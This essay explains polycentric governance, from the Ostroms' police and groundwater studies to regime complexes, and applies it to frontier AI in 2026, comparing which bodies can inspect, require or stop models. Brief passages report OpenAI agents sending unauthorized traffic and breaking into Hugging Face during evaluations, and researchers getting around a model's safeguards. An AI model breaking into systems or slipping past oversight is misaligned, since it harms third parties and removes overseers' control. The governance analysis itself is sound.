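# Polycentric governance and shared responsibility for AI safety

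## What polycentric governance means and where the idea came from

In polycentric governance, several centers of authority decide independently but take account of one another within some shared rules. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to describe American metropolitan areas, where many towns, counties and special districts served one urban population and no one was in charge overall. Scholars have since applied it to forests, fisheries, the climate and artificial intelligence.

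Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write many of their own safety rules, while regulators, courts, insurers, standards bodies and international forums each have some authority over AI as well. People disagree about whether dividing authority this way can govern catastrophic risk, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, better than one lead authority could. The term "polycentric" needs defining first, because it means more than having many authorities.

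### Independence, adjustment and shared rules

The word "polycentric" seems to have entered political thought with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose essays appeared as *The Logic of Liberty* in 1951. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) describes Polanyi's contrast between two ways of organizing a social task. In a directed order, a superior commands subordinates and, in the extreme case, can order one of them to destroy another. In a polycentric order, many actors decide for themselves and adjust to what the others do, under general rules that bind them all. A market works this way as long as the law secures property and enforces contracts. Courts also work this way. Judges decide with considerable independence, but they have to argue in legal terms that the whole profession shares, and appeal judges review their reasoning.

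An arrangement that lacks one of these elements is not polycentric. It is delegation if a center has lent out some of its power and can take it back, and fragmentation if independent authorities ignore one another, which leaves gaps between them or puts contradictory demands on the people they govern. A fragmented field and a polycentric one can look the same from outside, so Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who brought the concept into the study of government, treated the difference as a matter for observation. They wrote that many jurisdictions count as a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or bring their conflicts to some central mechanism. Elinor Ostrom later quoted this passage in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

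Vincent Ostrom later admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the shared rules. The hardest part of the theory is explaining who makes and enforces them. Polanyi, on Ostrom's reading, assumed that government itself would still need some ultimate authority. Ostrom disagreed, citing the American constitution, whose limits several branches can enforce by vetoing one another. This works only as long as no single group dominates all the centers. He also argued that to perform efficiently, a polycentric system needs units that match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperation where joint action is beneficial, and somewhere to settle conflicts. Matching scale is the difficult requirement for AI, because a model trained under one government's rules can do harm worldwide.

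### The police studies

The 1961 article answered reformers who wanted one government for each metropolitan area. The reformers called the existing arrangement a "crazy-quilt pattern" and an "organized chaos". Ostrom and colleagues repeated the nickname "Gargantua" for the single dominant center the reformers wanted. They replied that overlap between agencies is not necessarily wasteful, as the reformers believed, because two agencies serving the same area may offer different services, as the FBI and a town police force do.

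Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague at Indiana University, tested the claim on policing. Official bodies were then pressing for police departments to merge, and in 1973 a national commission recommended abolishing every department with fewer than ten full-time officers. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, she reviewed such reports and found confident assertions but very little evidence. One task force had listed how many part-time officers the small departments employed as proof of poor service.

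Her own method was to compare neighborhoods with similar residents, some under a small local force and others under a big-city department, by asking people in both what had happened to them and how they rated their police. According to *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*, in the magazine Reason, she and the political scientist Gordon Whitaker studied three towns in Indianapolis that had kept their own services when the city merged with its county, and compared them with three similar city neighborhoods. The small forces did better on most measures and about as well on the rest.

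Ostrom and Whitaker found a starker contrast around Chicago. *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compares two poor, independent Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with three matched neighborhoods inside the city. Each village had a handful of full-time officers with little formal training, two or three cars that spent long periods in repair, and a police budget of about $40,000 a year. Chicago had more than 12,500 officers and spent over fourteen times as much on policing each of the three neighborhoods as a village spent on its own police. (Ostrom later described this as a gap per resident, but the original figure is per neighborhood.) Yet village residents reported police service as good as or better than city residents did. Four of the seven measures of residents' experiences were similar and three favored the villages, while the eight ratings of the police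 were split evenly between similar results and results that favored the villages.

Ostrom saw a role for large police agencies as well as small ones. The villages relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, and *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale* (Ostrom, 1976) explains why that makes sense. A crime laboratory has expensive equipment, so each test costs less when the lab runs more of them. Most departments, however, spend 80 to 90 percent of their money on staff, and enlarging a patrol force mostly adds layers of command. Ostrom reported a similar division of work across 80 metropolitan areas. Efficiency was higher where many departments provided direct services to citizens and only a few supplied radio communication and laboratory analysis, and two departments rarely duplicated a service for the same residents. A survey of about 2,000 people in 109 cities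 also gave some preliminary evidence that residents rate medium-sized forces highest.

These studies weakened the presumption that overlap means waste. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body, called fragmented local government "tragic for urban America" in 1974 but challenged that view in *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987). However, *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which Ostrom's findings had helped to support, has been generally ineffective where departments adopted it widely, and attributes this to the strategic interplay among federal, state and local police. This suggests that centers can adjust to one another in ways that make results worse.

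The police evidence carries less weight for catastrophic risk. It rests largely on residents' reports of everyday service, which they see often enough to judge, and poor policing in one village mostly affected only that village. A one-time disaster gives people no such repeated experience to judge from, and its harm can cross borders. Ostrom herself wrote that fighting organized crime, which also crosses boundaries, calls for very large agencies, often at the state or federal level.

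### From groundwater to the climate

Ostrom's better-known research began with a groundwater basin on the California coast, where private and public producers were pumping so much water that seawater was coming in. Groundwater is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is difficult to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. The standard remedies were private property or government control. Ostrom and her colleagues gathered cases, including irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, that undercut the assumption that officials always manage such resources better than users do. She also drew eight design principles from long-lived commons.

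Ostrom's Nobel lecture counts the global atmosphere among common-pool resources. In a 2010 paper on climate change, she argued that governments at every level, including cities, could start cutting emissions and learn from each other's attempts without waiting for a global treaty. But the global case lacks some of the options that, according to Ostrom, help make polycentric cities productive. Residents who dislike their town's services can move to the next town, and a town can replace one contractor with another, but nobody can move out of the atmosphere.

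Scholars of international relations developed a similar idea, the "regime complex", which is a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules for plant genetic resources, and Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate change in 2011. For climate, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the UN's framework convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, the World Bank, the G20, a network of cities and a coalition of financial firms.

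The term describes how governance is arranged and doesn't imply good results. A regime complex is polycentric if its members adjust to one another under some common principles, and fragmented if they do not. The Carnegie Endowment gives cyberspace as a cautionary example of a regime complex where discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation.

### Six considerations for AI

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, gave the choice its first sustained treatment for AI. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States had blocked it at the G7, and talks had moved to the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. The three researchers asked what the record of older international institutions suggests. (They use "fragmentation" neutrally, for any patchwork of bodies that differ in scope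 and membership, so a field that is fragmented in their sense may still be polycentric.)

One argument for a central body is that it can have more political power. The World Trade Organization is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no such central body, and its policies can conflict with each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate.

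There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, secretariats and reporting duties. This is inefficient, and it limits participation because poorer states and civil-society groups cannot afford to send someone to every meeting.

Cihon and colleagues argue that centralized governance can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. The Uruguay Round, with 125 parties, took 91 months to reach 38 percent. A central body may also fail to adapt once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great trouble reforming itself in the 1990s. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and critics raised this worry about corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. The researchers acknowledge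 that powerful actors can capture a fragmented regime too, because they are the ones who can staff every forum.

Another argument against a central body is that it must trade breadth against depth, since strict rules drive members away and wide membership leads to weaker rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join with the president's approval, without the Senate's, but the United States still left.

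Forum shopping means choosing whichever authority is most likely to give the answer one wants, and it can help or hurt. Developed countries moved intellectual property issues from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines, frustrated with the UN talks on conventional weapons, took the issue outside those talks and got the Ottawa Treaty.

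It is equally unclear whether one body or several would coordinate policy better. A single body reduces conflicting mandates, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate from the bottom up and, according to Ostrom's 2010 paper, may be more creative. The GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties eventually coalesced into the WTO, but this took decades, which is a long time to wait for coordination on AI.

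The evidence here is historical, with a case or two for each consideration, and it relies heavily on the WTO. Cihon and colleagues concede that the big economic institutions had American support and may just have expressed American power. The tally of considerations, two for, two against and two undecided, doesn't settle the question either. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be an improvement but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that in the meantime somebody should monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps. They considered only international institutions, which leaves out courts, insurers and national regulators, and mostly leaves out developers.

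### A matter of degree, and three positions

Centralization comes in degrees. Trade governance is highly but not entirely centralized, and environmental governance is much less so. It can also vary by task within a field, as when policing has many patrols but one crime laboratory. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central AI body might govern only high-risk applications or only computing hardware. Vincent Ostrom allowed that a mostly monocentric government can contain polycentric parts, and vice versa.

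Most of the disagreement over AI is therefore about who should have the final say, and there are three positions. Supporters of many centers want authority to stay divided, and expect those who hold it to check one another and adjust. Others want a single lead authority, national or international, with the final say over the whole field. In 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a version of this, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. A third group wants a lead body that governs mainly by enlisting others, such as auditors and standards bodies, and steers them more by support than by command. Political scientists call this orchestration.

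Governance by a single lead authority, by many centers or by an orchestrator can look similar on paper, but the three differ in who holds stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. A single lead authority would hold that power itself. With many centers, whichever center has jurisdiction holds it, and two centers may disagree. An orchestrator has few powers of command, so it would usually have to persuade someone else to use theirs.

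## Who holds authority over frontier AI in late 2026

The organizations with a say over frontier AI have very different powers. Some can inspect a model or a company's records, some can require a company to act, some can punish it afterwards, and a few can stop a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that no structure connects the three today. It doesn't count warnings, audits or published reports as control, because a developer can hear them and carry on anyway.

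### Developers and their boards

A company that trains a model can examine everything about it and halt it at any point, including during training, when few outsiders know the model exists. Most large developers have written safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when a model reaches them. The company chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy. In late 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public) that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*.

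Boards can hold stop authority too. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release, and Delaware's attorney general made that power a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring in October 2025. Governments rarely help secure stop authority inside a company. A committee can only act on what it knows, however, and Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. They also argue that nobody should trust a stop authority until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation.

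In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it is allowing embedded evaluators in at least some form. This kind of access lets evaluators see more but doesn't let them stop anything.

### The White House accord

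On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page voluntary agreement. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

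The accord has four layers:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
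4. An independent committee of the board that hears from both the internal team and the auditor and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, which might later become law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply with audits of very different quality. An auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the company's board, and if the board does nothing, the accord gives nobody else the power to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to make that case under existing law.

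### Federal agencies

The accord added to an earlier voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026. The order requires agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

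A developer can therefore stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch its mistakes. The public can't check the standard either. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them, and the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who reproduces the first page in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

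On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had launched days before. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce acted because Amazon researchers had reported getting around Fable's safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter, and says that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers, found the safeguards very strong.

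The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, wording that describes licensing. OpenAI limited the initial rollout of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said this should not become the long-term default.

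It isn't clear that the Commerce Department has the legal authority to issue another order like its export controls directive to Anthropic. The government had not yet published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* began to analyze it. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether this rule covers the Anthropic case, because the order targeted the models themselves and a chatbot's users receive only its outputs. Anthropic complied, and the dispute ended within three weeks. The episode shows that the US government can get a model taken down quickly, though its legal grounds for doing so remain open to challenge.

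The Commerce Department also controls exports of advanced chips, which gives it some influence over who can train large models abroad. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

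So far the Force coordinates and issues warnings. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the President's science advisers are to report on AI risk. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It is also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, which would conflict with its safety work if the leading American model were dangerous. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

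Ferguson's other agency, the FTC, has more legal power. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense of that kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In some privacy cases it has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Such investigations take a long time, and the FTC would normally need a settlement or a court order to stop a product.

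### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January. The first effect will be on inspection, because committee chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses, and Democrats and their outside allies have signaled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It is less clear who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

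New powers would require a law. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and displace only weaker state laws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Trump has resisted tighter regulation and can veto such a bill. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate), so a law granting authority to halt deployment would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

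The states may move sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas and Ohio. California and New York already have laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and attorneys general can sue developers that don't comply.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has the broadest written powers of any body outside the AI companies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its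 source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission may learn of a model during training, because developers have to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a certain threshold of computing power. But its strongest measures apply to what a company puts on the European market, and a company could respond by leaving that market and selling elsewhere.

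Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical staff and tests leading models, often before release, though it depends on agreements with developers for access. It can tell the company and the public what it finds but cannot block a model.

China requires something close to permission for offering generative AI to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, in practice before the service's public release. The regulator can also suspend a service. However, much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, and a model that could help someone build a weapon can still pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

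### International forums

No international body has comparable powers. The UN's scientific panel on AI advises governments and has no authority over companies. In its first brief, published on 21 September 2026 about the incidents at OpenAI, the panel warned that stopping the incidents gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The OECD runs a voluntary framework, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, for developers to report how they manage risk. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle et al., 2026) reports that officials and researchers at a meeting in April described disclosure as the foundation of such frameworks. If a developer stops sharing information, these forums have very little to work with.

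Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies and civil society take part in international talks on AI, but states still set the agenda, negotiate, and carry out the commitments, most of which are not legally binding. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is binding, but only on the states that join, and they decide how to apply it to companies.

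### The powers compared

| Body | Inspect | Require | Punish | Stop before release | Stop after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board and managers | Everything in their own company | Anything in their own company | Own staff | Yes, including training | Yes, unless others hold copies |
| European Commission | Documents and models | Risk reduction, incident reports | Fines up to 3% of turnover | No approval step | Yes, in the EU |
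| NSA and partner agencies | Models, if the developer agrees | Nothing | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Models, by agreement | Export licenses | Export penalties | By request; legal power disputed | Done once; legal basis disputed |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports (planned) | Nothing yet | No power of its own | No | No |
| FTC | Documents and testimony, by compulsion | Changes in practice, through orders | Penalties, mainly for breaking orders | Through a court or settlement | Through a court or settlement |
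| US Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Whatever it can pass into law | Contempt proceedings | Only by new law | Only by new law |
| US states | Safety plans and incident reports | Publication and reporting | Fines, through lawsuits | No approval step | Through a court |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, by agreement | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Filings and test results | Assessment and registration | Warnings, suspension | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, in China |
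| UN, OECD and G7 | What states and companies disclose | Nothing of companies | No | No | No |

All ten outside bodies can examine some aspect of frontier AI, or soon will be able to. Only the Chinese regulator routinely decides whether a model may be released to the public, and its decisions apply only in China and rest mostly on grounds other than catastrophic risk. The US government has limited one release through a request and reversed another through an order that a court might not uphold. Courts can order a company to stop, but only after someone brings a case.

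Release is also a late point to intervene. None of the ten has a clear, tested power to halt a training run or to stop a company from using a finished model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations.

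## The case for many centers of authority

The argument for many centers of authority has five parts. AI is too new and too general for any single body to understand well enough to govern. Independent bodies can respond sooner than one that needs everyone's agreement. When one of them makes a mistake, the others don't have to repeat it. Dividing authority also keeps any one government, agency or company from gaining unchecked power over AI. Finally, a single authority is politically impossible, at least internationally. Someone can accept this last claim and reject the rest, and many people who expect authority to be divided don't especially like the idea.

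### Who knows enough to govern AI?

A full version of the argument comes from Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, which they wrote for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The UN secretary-general had endorsed the atomic-style agency that OpenAI's founders proposed. Kerry and colleagues consider such plans "premature and ill-suited" to the problem. They prefer a "network of networks", in which governments, standards bodies, safety institutes, companies and academics each do part of the work and build on what the others produce. (Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft to CEPS. Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings.)

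Kerry and colleagues conclude that no one government or body can keep up with AI without help from industry, universities and civil society. They point out that developers don't fully understand how their own models work, and were surprised at how well language models could write computer code. Models also change after release, when other people train them further on new data.

In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues reach a similar view from the science of complex adaptive systems. In such a system, many agents react to one another locally and produce patterns that nobody planned, and a small change can sometimes tip the whole system into a different state. This makes forecasts unreliable, so regulators do better to watch for problems and adjust. LaForge and colleagues warn that an overly centralized approach could block the feedback that would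 correct a harmful trend.

This argument is most convincing for everyday uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that governance will increasingly emerge where people use AI, in credit decisions, drug laboratories, city governments and medical care. A hospital regulator knows things about diagnosis that a world AI agency would not. But the article explicitly excludes chips and data centers, and a hospital regulator would have no way to notice a model that slipped out of control inside its developer's data center. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about that kind of danger, and one agency with the legal right to inspect them might learn more than fifty agencies without that right.

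### Speed, and the cost of a mistake

LaForge and colleagues point out that the computing power used to train AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, while laws change slowly. International bodies can be even slower. The UN's climate panel, a popular model for AI governance, publishes its main assessments every six to seven years.

Kerry and colleagues offer the G7 as evidence that a network can move faster. Japan raised AI with the other G7 countries in 2016. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, which adopted principles in 2019. Forty-four countries came to support these principles, and the G20 used them for its own declaration. After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 started the Hiroshima process. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers, the G7 turned these into a code of conduct before the end of 2023, and 49 more governments joined a group to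 support it. The OECD then worked out how companies should report on their compliance. None of these bodies could give orders to the others, and each built on earlier work, which is the mutual adjustment that polycentric theory requires.

The speed here, however, was in drafting voluntary texts. The fastest known compulsory action against a frontier model, the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, came from a single agency. Supporters of many centers can also cite this case, since the department didn't have to wait for a world body to agree. It shows that an independent center can act quickly if it has its own power, but most of the bodies in the G7's network have no power over companies.

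A single authority could misjudge a model, and everybody would have to live with the result. LaForge and colleagues worry that policymakers will panic over a new capability and write rules that lock in more dangerous features of the technology. Kerry and colleagues expect many centers to produce "natural experiments", in which some efforts fail and others do better than expected. This only works if the centers make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all rely on the same tests. A failure also has to leave the other centers time to learn from it.

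Having many centers of authority contains the errors of an overly strict regulator much better than those of an overly lax one, and lax errors are the greater concern for catastrophic risk. If the European Commission wrongly takes a harmless model off the market, only Europeans lose the use of it. But if a regulator elsewhere wrongly clears a model that can help start a pandemic, the pandemic will spread to other countries.

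### Power over AI

A body that could halt any training run could use that power for purposes other than safety, such as blocking one company while letting a rival through, or keeping the technology from countries that its leading members dislike. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and analysts, who can refuse to take part in an abuse. If AI systems come to do much of that work, whoever controls the systems will need fewer people to cooperate. Supporters of many centers of authority therefore want to prevent anyone from controlling advanced AI by taking over one office. Under their approach, someone who wanted to abuse the technology would have to get past several bodies that can block one another, as in Vincent Ostrom's account of the American constitution.

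The order to Anthropic shows that this is a practical worry. The Commerce Department had a safety reason for the order, but a government with the same power and no court to restrain it could issue a similar one to a company that had merely annoyed the president.

LaForge and colleagues are more concerned about companies. They think the greatest risks could come from leaving AI research and development in a few hands, and that the corporations involved are already more powerful than most governments. They want countries to pay jointly for computing centers, training data and a network of public research hubs, so that people outside the big firms can build and study advanced models. Yet they also say good governance needs both safeguards against concentrated power and "transnational authority" that national borders don't impede. It is hard to create much transnational authority without giving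 some body the kind of power those safeguards are meant to prevent.

Spreading public authority among many bodies doesn't weaken a company and may strengthen it. Ten agencies with small budgets and no right to see a model can do little to check the company that built it. The argument from concentrated power therefore works only if each center is strong enough to resist the companies and the other centers. It's also disputed whether several regulators are harder for an industry to capture than one. A single authority can still be checked if courts and legislatures can overrule it, so the argument is considerably weaker against an ordinary national regulator than against an authority that nobody can overrule.

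### Best, or merely unavoidable

Kerry and colleagues think that many centers of authority are the best arrangement for AI. In their Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex for AI, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick also see advantages, but mostly they think the world has no alternative. They expect something "less elegant" than a single institution, and ask how to make it work.

Supporters of polycentric governance see practical advantages in it. Different institutions can work on science, military uses and access for poorer countries at the same time. Governments can invite everyone to discuss some subjects and a small group of capable or like-minded states to discuss others. They can also begin with declarations and voluntary codes, without waiting years for countries to ratify a treaty.

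Klein and Patrick also explain why they don't expect an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is hard to get, and a large program, which is hard to hide. AI is a broad set of technologies that, apart from the most advanced chips, spread easily. Private companies do most of the development and have little reason to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted nuclear restraint because each could destroy the other. Klein and Patrick saw nothing comparable in AI when they wrote in 2024, only a race between the United States and China.

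They give a regime complex four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and collective security, which includes preventing catastrophe. They expected the scientific job to come first because it was the least political. The UN now has its scientific panel, although Rondeaux (2026), in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, uses the panel to point out that governments are still early in the conversation. They expected collective security to be the hardest. If they are right, the politically feasible arrangement will be slowest at the job that matters most for catastrophic risk.

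In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) take a position somewhere between these views. They call strengthening the existing "weak regime complex" the "most desirable and realistic" option. Their reasons are mostly about feasibility, since states see AI as a source of advantage over each other and existing international institutions work badly. But they acknowledge that the present arrangement isn't doing well. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its tools into practice, and the rest faced no consequences because the recommendation isn't binding.

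The Council on Foreign Relations article goes furthest in accepting incompatible rules. It describes the EU, China, American states and dozens of other governments as building them, says this is "not a failure", and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate the rules will shape AI's future. That may be good advice for a company, but it falls short as a defense of polycentric governance because incompatible rules suggest that the authorities aren't adjusting to one another. Klein and Patrick, by contrast, want governments to negotiate shared principles from the start so that their institutions complement each other.

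These differences would matter if the politics changed. Suppose a disaster persuaded Washington and Beijing to set up a joint agency with the power to stop training runs. People who support many centers only because nothing else is possible would no longer have a reason to support them, while those who fear concentrated power would have a new one. The argument from feasibility also has little force for national governments, because a parliament with the votes can create a single AI regulator without the consent of a rival power.

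### The state in the background

One objection is that successful polycentric systems often have a strong state behind them. The village police near Chicago could call on a county sheriff. The water users on the California coast negotiated their agreement during a lawsuit, and a court made it binding. Kerry and colleagues cite ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names, to show that stakeholders can govern themselves internationally for a long time. But they also say that a US agency appointed ICANN's original board, though it then left the organization largely alone.

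Morrison, Adger and colleagues examined European river management, a UN forest scheme and the protection of Australia's Great Barrier Reef in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019). They concluded that "the shadow of hierarchy is ever-present" in polycentric systems. People cooperate partly because they know a government could impose something they would like less. Morrison and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, and cite research in which polycentric arrangements successfully drew on central state control.

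Supporters of many centers can accept most of this. A state can enforce contracts, compel testimony and settle disputes without being the single lead authority over AI. Courts and legislatures in the United States or the EU can fill that role if they choose to, but no state fills it for the international forums.

A group of powerful countries can sometimes take its place. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. This informal body rates countries on their laws, and private banks reduce their business in countries it blacklists. Klein and Patrick's paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries' AI rules in the same way, so that companies would avoid places with low standards. But money laundering controls work because most countries need access to rich countries' banks. An AI version would need similar leverage, perhaps over access to advanced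 chips, and China and the United States would each have to decide whether to accept ratings from the other's allies. Klein and Patrick also warn that rival groups of countries could copy the method and divide the world further.

### Who can attend every meeting

A second objection is that having many forums favors those with the resources to attend all of them and choose the one that suits them. *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on the climate, forests and oceans and found that scholars of polycentric governance had long neglected such differences in power.

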